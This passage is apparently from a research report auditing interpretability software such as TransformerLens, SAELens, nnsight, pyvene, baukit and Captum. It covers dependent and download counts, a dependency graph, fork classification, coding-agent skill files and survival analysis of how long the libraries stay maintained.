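
One project can appear in all four layers, so she should report the four counts separately and never add them up.

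### The counts that exist

In July 2025, the Ecosyste.ms entry for Hugging Face's *transformers* listed 2,589 dependent packages and 31,800 dependent repositories. Even this very widely used library had about 12 dependent repositories for each dependent package.

| Library | Dependent packages | Dependent repositories | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2,589 (July 2025) | 31,800 (July 2025) | 70.5 million a month (July 2025) |
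| Captum | 51 (before March 2025), 65 (by December 2025) | 2, French public-sector code only | 59,740 a week (by December 2025) |
| nnsight | 2 (June 2024) | 1 (June 2024) | 2,970 a month (June 2024) |
| SAELens | 2 (April 2025) | None found | 18,241 a week (May 2026) |
| TransformerLens | None found | None found | 19,350 a week (May 2026) |
| pyvene | None found | None found | None found |
| baukit | None found | None found | Installed from GitHub |

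"None found" means that no published count was found, so the library may still have dependents. No count of undeclared imports or of papers was found for any of the six interpretability libraries either.

Captum's figure of 51 packages comes from code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, a French government index. Copies of the page from June 2025 and August 2026 show the same total, and both list ten versions of Captum. Version 0.8.0, released in March 2025, was the eleventh, so the count predates it. The figure of 65 comes from Cloudsmith, a company that hosts software packages. Its *Captum* page lists fewer stars for the library than Ecosyste.ms had already recorded in September 2025, so some of Cloudsmith's data was probably out of date. The number of dependents may have risen between the two counts, or the two services may count differently.

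The index also lists just two repositories that depend on Captum, because it covers only French public-sector code. One contains a project for the French health ministry and still counts as a dependent, although code.gouv.fr showed in August 2026 that it had not changed for more than three years. An auditor who wants to know how many people use Captum now should count only repositories with a recent commit.

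The nnsight and SAELens figures are too old to be a good guide to 2026. Each library had two dependent packages in June 2024, when nnsight had been on PyPI for eight months and SAELens for about two. In April 2025 SAELens still had two, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, but its monthly downloads had grown from 2,577 to 16,800.

### Why the measures disagree

One explanation for SAELens is that many more researchers were using it without publishing packages of their own. But many projects also download all their dependencies automatically to run their tests each time somebody changes the code. PyPI Stats, a download-counting site, warns that most of these downloads look the same as a person's in the data.

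Mirrors, which are complete copies of PyPI, also add to download counts. According to a different site also called PyPI Stats, they fetch each new version soon after its release, so a project that publishes often gets more of this traffic. SAELens had 239 versions by May 2026 and TransformerLens had 63. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only downloads made with pip. This excludes mirror downloads but still includes those from automated tests, which usually use pip too.

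The package transformers-interpret, which explains the predictions of Hugging Face models, shows how unstable download counts can be. pepy.tech's *transformers-interpret* implies about 41,700 downloads in the latest quarter, but only 4,498 in the latest 30 days. If both periods end on the same day, the two earlier months averaged about 18,600. It seems more likely that someone switched off an automated job than that three-quarters of the users left within a month.

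Installing SAELens normally installs TransformerLens as well, so SAELens downloads also raise the TransformerLens count. In May 2026, DepScope listed 19,350 weekly downloads for TransformerLens and 18,241 for SAELens. If every SAELens download had also produced a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 of the weekly TransformerLens downloads would have come from people who wanted TransformerLens itself. The real number is probably higher, since mirrors inflate the SAELens count more and pip doesn't download a package that is already installed. Still, adding the two figures would count many of the same people twice.

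GitHub stars measure interest, and people often star projects they never install. In June 2024, nnsight had 155 stars and SAELens had 53, but each had two dependent packages. In April 2025, SAELens had 313 stars and 16,800 downloads a month, while dictionary-learning, another library for training sparse autoencoders, had 253 stars but only 194 downloads a month. dictionary-learning had been on PyPI for just two months, and many of its users had probably already installed it from GitHub, which PyPI's download counts don't include.

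PyPI download counts also miss some installations of better-known libraries. The main demo notebook for TransformerLens installs the library from GitHub, so running it doesn't add to the count. A list of Python packages from the University of Maryland, Baltimore shows a copy of TransformerLens installed from a file on a local disk. PyPI would have no record of that installation either, however many people use the computer.

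baukit is the extreme case because its README offers only the GitHub installation. By January 2025, 182 people had starred baukit and 14 had forked it, but a ranking by PyPI dependents would put it last or leave it out. A text search for `from baukit import` is the only cheap way to find its users. Even that would miss anyone who pasted the `Trace` code into their own project.

### A worked graph of 13 packages

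Package pages contain enough information to draw part of the downstream graph. In this drawing, each package appears below one it depends on. Dashes mark optional dependencies, which the package can run without.

```
better-abc
└── TransformerLens
    ├── SAELens
    │   └-- glassbox-mech-interp (optional)
    ├── glassbox-mech-interp
    ├── auto-circuit
    ├── neuronscope-cli
    ├── circuit-tracer
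    └-- InterpLens (optional)

nnsight
├── nnterp
├── interpreto
└-- circuit-tracer (optional)

pyvene
└── pyreft
```

The evidence is better for some dependencies than for others. PyPI Stats' *glassbox-mech-interp*, a March 2026 page about a tool for auditing models, lists TransformerLens as a required dependency and SAELens as an optional one. auto-circuit's project file names TransformerLens. Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server* reports that installing neuronscope-cli, a command-line tool, in September 2026 also installed TransformerLens 3.6.0. PyPI's *InterpLens* describes a visual debugger that installs TransformerLens only if the user asks for the full bundle.

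DepScope lists TransformerLens among the 14 dependencies of SAELens 6.43.0 but doesn't mark which are optional. TransformerLens is probably required, since a set of instructions for coding agents also lists it as a requirement. DepScope's 44 entries for interpreto are even more mixed and include tools for building its documentation. nnsight is near the top of that list, beside PyTorch, so it is probably required too.

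The edge from nnterp to nnsight is based on Dumas's description of nnterp as built on top of nnsight. The edge from pyreft to pyvene is based on the pyreft README, which calls pyvene the library's "backbone". Both descriptions are clear, but the auditor should check the declared dependencies before publishing the graph.

circuit-tracer has the most complicated entry. It traces which features inside a model led to an output, and it can run on either of two libraries. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, TransformerLens is the default, while nnsight is slower, still experimental, and necessary for Google's Gemma 3 models. The drawing therefore treats TransformerLens as required and nnsight as optional. If the package declares both as required, pip will insist on both, whichever one the user wants. (The version on PyPI also comes from a user's fork, although its suggested citation points to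 Decode Research's repository.)

Ecosyste.ms can label a required dependency as optional. It does this with PyTorch for TransformerLens 1.16.0, which can't run without it. The developers set one PyTorch version range for Linux and another for other systems, and Ecosyste.ms seems to call any entry with a condition optional. In the original metadata, an optional dependency has a condition that starts with `extra`, while a platform condition starts with something like `sys_platform`.

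Once the edges are recorded, the auditor can count how many packages depend on each package directly and how many depend on it through any chain of dependencies.

| Package | Direct dependents, required only | Direct dependents, with optional | Total reach, required only | Total reach, with optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better-abc | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| TransformerLens | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| nnsight | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
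| pyvene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAELens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If TransformerLens disappeared from PyPI, new installations of SAELens, glassbox-mech-interp, auto-circuit and neuronscope-cli would fail. circuit-tracer would lose its default way of running models, and might not install until someone edited its dependency list. InterpLens would lose one of its engines but could still attach to ordinary PyTorch models. nnterp, interpreto and pyreft would be unaffected.

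SAELens doesn't list PyTorch among its 14 dependencies, presumably because TransformerLens brings it in. A count of PyTorch's direct dependents would therefore miss SAELens, and anyone who removed TransformerLens from the list would also have to add PyTorch.

A popular package rarely disappears from PyPI, but its developers often remove parts of it. Larson plans to remove the old loader, `HookedTransformer`, in TransformerLens 4. circuit-tracer builds its default model class on that loader, and neuronscope-cli uses it to load every model. Both projects would have to switch to the new loader or stay on version 3. auto-circuit would be unaffected for a while because its version limit excludes the next major version.

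The graph is a minimum because it includes only packages whose pages named one of these libraries. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, announced a tool called interp-engine in *The Residual Stream* on 31 August 2026, and the tool's dependencies still need checking. Pyvene can now run on top of nnsight, and if it declares nnsight as a dependency, nnsight's reach would grow by two.

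The graph contains some evidence that developers build on earlier tools. Glama describes neuronscope-cli as a wrapper around TransformerLens for one narrow job, not a replacement for TransformerLens, nnsight or SAELens. But the reuse is shallow. Eight tools build on TransformerLens, nnsight or pyvene but have nothing in the graph built on them. Of these, only auto-circuit has a published count of dependents, and that count is zero. Most of the eight are new, so they may gain dependents later.

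### Packages that few users have heard of

better-abc has only one direct dependent in the graph, but six packages would fail without it. It is a small addition to Python's tools for defining classes. TransformerLens has listed it since at least version 1.16.0, and still did in version 3.1.0. A researcher who trains autoencoders with SAELens installs better-abc without choosing it, and she would have no reason to mention it in a paper.

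In *Biomedical open source software*, Brown, Druskat and colleagues (2024) traced the dependencies of software mentioned in biomedical papers through PyPI and two registries for the R language. They then ranked the packages by centrality, which measures how much of the network relies on each one. This identifies foundation libraries that other software needs but researchers rarely see. Citation counts tend to miss the developers of these libraries, as do funders who rely on those counts.

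An auditor could do the same for interpretability by starting with the libraries that papers name and tracing their dependencies. PyTorch and Transformers would come first, but large companies support them. The more useful results would be further down the list, among packages such as better-abc, fancy-einsum and jaxtyping, which TransformerLens also lists as dependencies. A package like that may have a single volunteer maintainer and very few GitHub stars.

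Total reach doesn't measure how hard a package would be to replace. The maintainers of TransformerLens could probably write their own version of the few functions they use from better-abc in an afternoon, but nobody could do that with PyTorch. *Designing Abandabot* (2026), based on interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, found four things that determine how much an abandoned dependency matters: how deeply a project has built it in, whether there are alternatives, how important its function is, and pressures from outside the project. By all four, losing better-abc would probably matter little. TransformerLens is deeply built into circuit-tracer, though nnsight is a partial alternative.

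### Instruction files for coding agents

AI coding agents write a growing share of research code, and some developers now publish instruction files, often called skills, that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Orchestra Research has written skills for several interpretability libraries. An agent loads a skill when a user's request matches the skill's description.

The file for SAELens, as distributed with Nous Research's Hermes agent in October 2026, describes SAELens as "the primary library" for training and analyzing sparse autoencoders. It lists SAELens 6.0.0 or later and TransformerLens 2.0.0 or later as dependencies, and its examples load models with `HookedTransformer`. Its instructions are to use TransformerLens alone for basic analysis, and either pyvene or TransformerLens for experiments that change activations.

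A July 2026 copy of Orchestra Research's *pyvene-interventions* divides the work in much the same way. Under its instructions, an agent should use pyvene for activation patching, TransformerLens for exploration, SAELens for autoencoders, and nnsight for very large models or more detailed control. Neither file mentions baukit or Captum.

These files are not dependents under the definition used here, because they are text, like a tutorial, and stay readable if the library disappears. If an agent follows one of them and writes a program that imports pyvene, the auditor should count that program as a dependent.

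However, the SAELens file has a field for dependencies, as a package does, and its examples would stop working without the library. An agent may also follow its instructions more literally than a student follows a tutorial, so one file could lead to hundreds of new programs. These seem good reasons to record the files in a separate column, as recommendations, with the date and the version each one requires.

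These recommendations could make a few libraries more dominant, whether or not they are the best maintained. The pyvene file recommends a library with no known release since May 2025. If agents keep choosing pyvene because of this file, its number of dependents could rise while nobody repairs it. The SAELens file sets no upper limit on the TransformerLens version, so its examples would fail with a version 4 that lacked the old loader. Its link to SAELens also still uses Bloom's old account.

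Health scores could have a similar effect. DepScope publishes its scores for agents to read. In May 2026 it gave interpreto 59 out of 100 and advised agents to consider alternatives. interpreto got 20 of the 25 points for maintenance but none of the 20 for popularity, with 88 downloads a week. Agents that followed this kind of advice would choose libraries that were already popular, which would make it harder for new libraries to gain users even if they were well maintained.

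It isn't clear how often agents use any of this. The repository that contains the pyvene file had 10,944 stars in July 2026, more than twice as many as Captum had in 2025, but those stars are for a whole collection of research skills. A count of how often agents load the pyvene file would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

neuronscope-cli is a clearer case. Agents can call it as a tool, and it runs TransformerLens each time, so it is an ordinary dependent whose user happens to be a program.

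### What dependents do when maintenance stops

Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers who had relied on an open-source package that its maintainers abandoned. Many had tried more than one solution. A typical developer first asked other users about alternatives, then switched to whichever one the community had accepted. Many felt they had little guidance and worked by trial and error. Some had prepared in advance by monitoring their dependencies, or by putting a thin layer of their own code between the project and the package so they would have less to rewrite.

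The developers often shared a problem with many strangers, and one of them could have saved the others time by publishing a repaired copy or a guide to switching. But each had other work and could hope somebody else would volunteer. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and Miller discusses ways to overcome it in her dissertation.

These interviews were with people who had noticed the problem and dealt with it. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025) examined how common that is by studying widely used packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) summarizes the results. Abandonment was common even among these packages, and it directly exposed hundreds of thousands of projects, most of which never removed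 or replaced the abandoned package. Projects were more likely to do so if they managed their dependencies carefully or if the package's owners had publicly announced that they were stopping.

A library can keep its dependents for years after losing its maintainers, so a high count of dependents is weak evidence that anyone still maintains it. If pyvene turns out to be abandoned, pyreft will probably keep requiring it.

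*A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) points out that when many projects leave an unhealthy library, it becomes less likely to recover, which hurts the projects that can't switch. A library for a small field might have only a few users who can repair it, and if they leave first, the rest have nobody to ask. Volunteer groups that adopt abandoned packages can help, though they have to be careful whom they trust. In 2018 the owner of event-stream, an npm package, handed it to a stranger who then added code to steal cryptocurrency.

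The npm results may not fully apply to interpretability. A website has to keep running, but a paper's code has mostly served its purpose once the results are published. An author who recorded the exact version of every dependency has little reason to replace baukit two years later. Staying with an unmaintained library is riskier for a package like pyreft, which people still install for new projects.

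The finding about announcements is the easiest to act on. Bau could add a sentence to baukit's README saying whether he considers the library finished, replaced by nnsight, or still open to repairs, so that people who rely on it can decide whether to switch libraries.

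## Telling forks and copies from replacements

Until baukit's README says whether nnsight has replaced the library, an auditor might look for a successor among baukit's forks. Baukit had 14 forks in January 2025, but the count doesn't show what their owners did with them.

Larger fork counts have the same problem. Decode Research's GitHub page listed 196 forks of SAELens around November 2025, and Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/pytorch/captum* listed 542 forks of Captum around September.

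| Library | Forks | Stars | Forks per 100 stars | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 216 | 954 | 23 | May 2024 |
| baukit | 14 | 182 | 8 | January 2025 |
| pyvene | 82 | 732 | 11 | About April 2025 |
| Captum | 542 | 5,416 | 10 | About September 2025 |
| SAELens | 196 | About 1,000 | 20 | About November 2025 |
| nnsight | 91 | 951 | 10 | 26 May 2026 or later |

Relative to their size, TransformerLens and SAELens had the most forks of the libraries here, more likely because they had the most outside contributors than because they were the most fragmented. Someone who can't write to a repository normally has to fork it before proposing a change. The TransformerLens fork count dates from just after the month in which Meyer merged changes from about 20 people. In June 2024, SAELens had 31 forks and only 53 stars, probably because many of the people who knew about it were working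 on it.

Hard forks, which their owners develop as separate projects, are very rare. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) found 15,306 among the 47 million forks on GitHub in June 2019, or about one in 3,000. At that rate, the 1,141 forks in the table would include fewer than one hard fork. The rate may be higher for research libraries, since the 47 million include forks of coursework and document collections. Even at ten times the rate, the table would include only about four.

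### Four questions about a fork

An auditor can classify a fork by asking four questions:

1. Does it have commits that the original lacks?
2. Did that work continue for long after the split?
3. Did the original's maintainers merge it back?
4. Does anyone besides the owner use the fork?

A fork with no commits of its own is a saved copy. If a fork has commits and the original library's maintainers merged them, it was a contribution. If they didn't, and work on the fork soon stopped, it was probably an experiment. A fork is a hard fork if its owner kept developing it separately and other people use it. A hard fork counts towards fragmentation only if it does the same job as the original.

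An auditor can rule out most forks as replacements from GitHub's records, without downloading them. If a fork's last push is older than the fork, nobody has pushed to it since the split. A more recent push doesn't prove that the fork has new work of its own, because the owner may only have copied in updates from the original. For these forks, the auditor downloads both repositories and lists the commits that only the fork has.

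Zhou and colleagues used similar questions with numerical thresholds. They treated a fork as a candidate if it met any of five conditions, such as having 100 commits of its own, a year of development, or three pull requests from other people. They then removed candidates that had fewer than three stars or had at least 30 per cent of their commits merged back. They checked 300 of the remaining forks by hand, and 14 seemed to be misclassified.

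A new name is weak evidence of a hard fork. Only 5,568 of the 20,358 candidates with a new name were hard forks. A description containing "fork of" is even weaker evidence, since only 551 of the 10,609 candidates with that phrase were hard forks.

Captum's developers seem to import accepted changes as new commits, so a contributor's original commit still appears to exist only in her fork. Zhou and colleagues warn that such merges are hard to track. Before calling a Captum fork separate, the auditor should search Captum's history for the title of each change in the fork.

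### Seven copies of interpretability libraries

The seven copies below illustrate how well a reader can answer the four questions from ordinary public records, but they are a convenience sample, so they can't show how common each kind of fork is.

| Copy | Evidence | Most likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| alan-cooney/TransformerLens | No stars or forks, last push seven months before the check | Personal or contributor's fork |
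| zygi/TransformerLens | Early README, with instructions to install the original | Saved copy |
| SAELens, unchanged name | One star, original README | Saved copy |
| SAELens-Mustafa | New name, original README | Unclear |
| Captum | README asks for Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.2 | Saved copy, years out of date |
| chanind/dictionary_learning | No stars, four recorded pushes | Contributor's fork |
| saev | 419 commits after the first split, 39 stars | Hard fork |

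Most of these verdicts are provisional because they aren't based on comparing commits. For example, Ecosyste.ms' *alan-cooney / TransformerLens* gives the date of the last push but doesn't show whether the commits were new. The renamed SAELens copy could contain months of separate work even though its README is old.

Chanin maintains SAELens, which competes with dictionary_learning, but his fork of dictionary_learning may be a sign of cooperation between the two projects. Ecosyste.ms lists four pushes, one creation event and one deletion for dictionary_learning, with the last push around the time he made the fork. Contributors often leave this pattern when they make a branch, propose a change and then delete the branch.

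saev is the only clear hard fork of the seven. It trains sparse autoencoders on models that process images. According to PyPI's *saev*, it began as a fork of HugoFry's code, which was itself a fork of Joseph Bloom's. Ecosyste.ms' *saev* counts 69 commits by Bloom, 102 by HugoFry and 317 by Samuel Stevens, its current developer. Seven people other than Stevens have opened issues.

SAELens's fork count probably leaves out saev, because the Ecosyste.ms record doesn't mark saev as a fork. Zhou and colleagues would have missed it too, since they searched only repositories that GitHub labels as forks. An auditor can find such cases by searching READMEs for "forked from". saev still requires TransformerLens and does a job SAELens wasn't built for, so it is better evidence of accumulation than of fragmentation.

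Many hard forks start as attempts to contribute. More than half of the 18 developers Zhou and colleagues interviewed had first meant to send their changes back, but met obstacles such as unresponsive maintainers or rejected pull requests. Pull requests to TransformerLens waited a long time for replies in early 2024, so forks from that period are worth checking especially closely.

Among 14,254 hard forks of active projects, both versions stayed active in only 5 per cent of cases. The fork outlived the original in 51 per cent and stopped first in 44 per cent. Only about one hard fork in six exchanged code with the original after the split, so repairs to one version usually didn't reach the other.

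### Searching for pasted code

Vendored copies are harder to find than forks because GitHub doesn't link them to the original. An auditor has to search for names that few other programmers would choose. For baukit, `Trace` and `show` are too common, but Bau's README also mentions `TraceDict`, `nethook` and `reserve_dir`, which are better search terms.

Searching for the line that defines a function or class, rather than just its name, helps separate copies of baukit's code from repositories that import it. A repository that contains `from baukit import TraceDict` depends on baukit, while one that contains `class TraceDict` probably has its own copy. After excluding forks and baukit itself, one can compare the remaining files with the original. The dates also need checking, because Bau may have used some of this code in earlier projects, and two matching files could both come from something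 older than baukit.

Some developers ask users to copy their library. The dictionary_learning README, for example, has instructions to put the library in a subdirectory of the user's own project. A search for `class ActivationBuffer` or `def trainSAE` would find many of these copies. Some users may instead have added the folder as a Git submodule, a link to an exact version of another repository. Git records these links in a file called `.gitmodules`, so the auditor should also search that file for the library's address.

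The number of copies found is a minimum. A name search misses private code, renamed functions, and ports to other frameworks. GitHub's code search also covers only the default branch and skips very large files, which can include notebooks with saved plots. World of Code can find an identical file under a new name, but not a copy in which even one character has changed.

### When users, code or ideas move

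Copying also happens when a feature moves from one library to another. In spring 2024, contributors to TransformerLens added HookedSAETransformer, a class that inserts sparse autoencoders into a running model. Meyer removed the class just before releasing version 2.0 and directed its users to SAELens. SAELens now has a class of the same name, so the code probably moved there too. The class had been in TransformerLens for only a few weeks, so few people can have relied on it there.

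This was a division of labor more than a replacement. SAELens took over the autoencoders and continued to use TransformerLens to run models.

SAELens also gained users from sae_vis, a library by Callum McDougall that draws charts of what each autoencoder feature responds to. According to SourcePulse's *sae_vis*, he stopped actively maintaining it after moving to a new role. He still accepts contributions but refers people who want more active development to SAELens.

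The clearest link between baukit and nnsight is Bau himself. Both libraries let users work with activations inside a Python `with` block, so at least one idea seems to have carried over. But baukit attaches a hook to a named layer, while nnsight first turns the experiment into a graph of operations (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.) and can then send that graph to NDIF for remote execution, which would have required mostly new code. Searching nnsight for baukit's distinctive names would show whether any of the old code survived.

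Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller built dictionary_learning on nnsight, and were already warning the library's users in March 2024 that nnsight might change. Marks and Mueller also co-wrote the nnsight paper, so people close to Bau were choosing nnsight for new work within weeks of baukit's last known push. It is unknown whether outside users followed.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote its own trainer for sparse autoencoders because it wanted a different design. The README contrasts this trainer, which computes activations as needed, with SAELens, which saves them to disk. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, saving one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes about 8 terabytes. Recomputing them takes no storage, but a researcher who tries ten settings has to run the model ten times.

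EleutherAI has caching on its list of planned additions, but it has no plans to support the L1 penalty, which many trainers use to keep most features at zero. This penalty grows with the total size of the active features. EleutherAI's trainer instead keeps a fixed number of the largest features and sets the rest to zero, a method it took from a 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues. There is no sign that any of its code or users came from SAELens.

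The sparse_autoencoder package, from the AI Safety Foundation, has no known link to SAELens either. Ecosyste.ms recorded 184 stars and 39 forks for it in October 2024, three months after the last push.

| Move or comparison | Users | Code | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens to SAELens | Meyer directed them | Probably | Yes |
| sae_vis to SAELens | McDougall directed them | Unknown | Probably |
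| Bloom's trainer to saev | Mostly a new group | Yes | Yes |
| baukit to nnsight | Unknown outside Bau's circle | Unknown | Probably |
| SAELens and EleutherAI's trainer | No sign | No sign | A deliberate contrast |
| SAELens and sparse_autoencoder | No sign | No sign | Unknown |

### The case for fragmentation

Sparse-autoencoder training is the strongest example of several libraries doing the same job. In addition to the trainers above, Ecosyste.ms' *mlsae* lists mlsae and links it to a single ICLR 2025 paper. SAELens, dictionary_learning, EleutherAI's trainer and sparse_autoencoder are four general trainers for language models, while mlsae and saev have narrower purposes.

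Differences in method don't fully explain the separate trainers. dictionary_learning includes seven training methods, among them both the L1 penalty and the approach EleutherAI prefers, so one library could have served both sides. EleutherAI also wanted a separate trainer to keep the code simple and the options few. That is a real benefit, but every developer who makes the same choice adds another trainer for somebody to maintain.

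Names cause trouble too. All the expressions below refer to the output of the same GPT-2 layer, number 5 when counting from zero:

| Library | Name or expression |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | `hidden_states[6]` |
| baukit | `Trace(model, 'transformer.h.5')` |
| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| nnsight | `model.transformer.h[5].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` |

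The output of layer 5 is called `resid_5` in dictionary_learning but is `hidden_states[6]` in Transformers, because the Transformers list starts with the embeddings, the numbers that enter the first layer. If a researcher gives `hidden_states[5]` to an autoencoder for `resid_5`, it receives the output of layer 4. Both activations have the same length, so the program runs normally and the features may look sensible.

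Developers often justify a new tool by pointing to the faults of older ones. Dumas, for example, presents nnterp as a solution to the manual upkeep TransformerLens needs and the lack of standard names in nnsight. InterpLens's developer complains on PyPI of "Notebook Fragmentation", meaning that each new model requires hundreds of lines of custom hook and plotting code.

These complaints are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone presenting a new tool has a reason to emphasize what the old ones lack. Both new tools use existing libraries, which is more telling.

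### A common interface over the original models

nnterp shows how a small library can reduce the naming problem. When a researcher loads GPT-2, nnterp renames `transformer.h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn`, and the final normalization to `ln_final`. It gives the same names to the matching parts of Llama. The original names still work, so she can use ordinary nnsight code for anything nnterp doesn't cover.

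Renaming alone wouldn't be enough, because some layers return a tuple and others a plain tensor, which makes `output[0]` risky. nnterp's `layers_output[5]` always gives the activation itself. If a model has unusual names, the researcher can supply her own translations.

nnterp also runs tests each time it loads a model. It checks the shapes of the outputs and whether an edit changes the model's answer. If the user has asked for attention probabilities, which describe how much each position draws on the others, it checks that they add up to 1. Transformers 4.54 changed what Llama and Qwen layers return. According to Dumas, this caused silent errors in many experiments, but nnterp's tests detected the change on the first day.

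nnterp has limits. Dumas tested it with 26 model classes, and support for attention probabilities was unfinished in four of them. That feature relies on the names of variables inside the Transformers code, so an update can break it. In November 2025, nnterp also didn't yet support remote experiments through NDIF. And it introduced yet another set of names, which will only reduce confusion if other developers adopt them. Dumas was considering integration with nnsight itself, which would help.

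The libraries are also becoming more alike internally. nnsight, pyvene and baukit have always worked on the original model, and TransformerLens now does so too through TransformerBridge. dictionary_learning can load one type of autoencoder from SAELens if both libraries are installed.

Sharing model code matters more than agreeing on names. If two libraries run the same model code with the same weights and settings, they should produce the same activations. A researcher then needs only a short list of name translations to check a colleague's result in another library or use an autoencoder trained there. When each library had its own version of the model, researchers also had to work out whether a difference came from the experiment or the model code.

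### Rewrites by coding agents

Coding agents could weaken the case for sharing any of this code. If an agent can write the hooks for a new model in a minute, a researcher may not bother to learn nnsight and may keep a private tool in her repository instead.

In the known cases, AI models have both written new tools and extended existing ones. An AI model wrote the first version of IRTK, a separate toolkit, whereas Claude's adapters extended TransformerLens. The developer of saev provides its documentation as a text file for AI models, and two of saev's pull requests are labelled "codex", the name of OpenAI's coding agent. The instruction file for SAELens encourages agents to reuse existing code. There is no comparison in any of these cases between the effort of a rewrite and the effort of using a library.

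As with the TransformerLens adapters, agents probably save more time on writing code than on checking it. Suppose a researcher needs six hours to write hooks for a new model and two to check them, or three hours to learn a library and one to check the result. The library saves her four hours. If an agent cuts the writing and the learning to half an hour each, the library saves only one hour, all of it from checking. These times are guesses, but they suggest that tests like nnterp's will become a larger part of what a shared library offers, and that a researcher who skips the checks will see no reason to use a shared library.

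Agents are therefore most likely to rewrite short hook scripts. Autoencoder libraries will probably be replaced less often, because researchers also use them to load autoencoders that others have trained. An agent can easily rewrite the loader, but retraining the autoencoder would still take a lot of computing time.

An auditor could test this by repeating the random sample of papers with public code for each year from 2023 to 2026. She would count the repositories that import an interpretability library and those that only call `register_forward_hook`, PyTorch's own function for attaching a hook. If the hook-only share rose sharply after coding agents became common, that would suggest rewrites were replacing reuse. She would need to compare papers with similar experiments, since a shift towards simpler experiments could produce the same rise.

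## Comparing the libraries with studies of research-software survival

Two of the six libraries, baukit and pyvene, are probably dormant. Whether that is a lot depends on how long research software usually lasts, and published estimates range from 15 days to nearly eight years. Much of that range exists because researchers counted different software and used different criteria for when it had become inactive.

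### Lifespans of libraries that are still alive

Averaging the ages at which libraries stopped underestimates lifespan because it leaves out libraries that are still active. The average for baukit and pyvene is about 22 months, but Captum has been active for six and a half years. Including the active libraries at their present ages raises the average to 38 months, which is still too low because it treats them as if they had all stopped today.

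Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids both mistakes. It counts the time during which each library was observed to be alive. If a library was still alive when observation ended, statisticians call its lifespan censored, meaning that we know only a minimum. Captum's lifespan, for example, is at least 78 months.

The table gives the earliest known public date for each library and its latest known sign of activity. baukit and pyvene count as stopped under the 12-month rule, assuming nobody has pushed to them since the last check. (SAELens had published many more versions by May 2026, so it was still active after its earlier record ended.)

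| Library | Start | Latest known activity | Months | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyvene | December 2023 | September 2025 | 21 | Stopped |
| baukit | February 2022 | February 2024 | 24 | Stopped |
| SAELens | April 2024 | May 2026 | 25 | Censored |
| nnsight | October 2023 | May 2026 | 31 | Censored |
| TransformerLens | August 2022 | September 2026 | 49 | Censored |
| Captum | October 2019 | April 2026 | 78 | Censored |

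A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the estimated share of libraries still alive at each age. It starts at 1 and drops only at ages when a library stopped. At each drop, the auditor works out what share of the libraries still under observation carried on, and multiplies the previous estimate by that share.

- At 21 months, all six were under observation and pyvene stopped, so the estimate is 5/6, or 0.83.
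- At 24 months, five were left and baukit stopped, so the estimate is 0.83 × 4/5, or 0.67.

No other library has stopped, so the curve stays at 0.67. This equals the simple proportion of surviving libraries, four in six, because the two that stopped did so before any surviving library's record ended.

The two methods give different answers under a 24-month rule. pyvene isn't dormant yet, so its lifespan is censored at 21 months and it is no longer counted when baukit stops. The estimate after 24 months is therefore 4/5, or 0.80. The plain share is 5/6, or 0.83, because it includes pyvene as a survivor at 24 months, although nobody has seen it active at that age.

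Even 0.80 is probably too high, because the method assumes that a censored library was as likely to continue as others of its age. That assumption is reasonable for nnsight, whose record ends only because observation stopped, but not for pyvene, whose record ends because it stopped receiving commits.

The curve is also fragile beyond 31 months, where it depends only on TransformerLens and Captum. If TransformerLens had stopped in September 2026, the estimate would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.33.

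### The uncertainty in a sample of six

Suppose that baukit turns out to be abandoned and pyvene doesn't. The share is then one in six, or 17 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 64 per cent. To find the ends of the interval, the auditor solves two equations for p, the true share of abandoned libraries:

Lower end: 1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.025

Upper end: (1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵ = 0.025

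If the true abandonment rate were at the lower end of the range, only 2.5 per cent of random samples of six libraries would include at least one abandoned library. If it were at the upper end, only 2.5 per cent would include one or none.

If pyvene is abandoned as well, the share is two in six, with an interval from 4 to 78 per cent. Neither library has yet been through the installation test, so the count could still be zero, with an interval from 0 to 46 per cent.

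The six libraries are mostly well-known ones rather than the random sample that all three intervals require, so survivorship bias adds to the uncertainty from chance. Estimating a share near one in six to within ten percentage points would require a random sample of about 55 libraries, but the awesome list of October 2024 had 14.

### How long other research software lasts

Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think!*, built the largest relevant sample. They started with 131 million projects in World of Code and kept those with at least 10 files, more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. They then used two OpenAI models to identify the scientific software from the projects' README files, which left a catalogue of 18,247 projects called SciCat.

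A project counted as abandoned if it had no commits in the last six months of the study's data, which ended in 2023. Of 18,244 projects, 11,631 were abandoned, or 64 per cent. The interval for one failure in six just reaches 64 per cent, so the six libraries couldn't rule out a failure rate this high even if they were a random sample.

The average SciCat project survived for 6.44 years within a 15-year window. This figure is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to 15 years, so a project that lasts 30 years counts as 15. The same calculation for the six interpretability libraries, with both dormant ones counted as stopped, gives an average of 39.5 months within a 48-month window.

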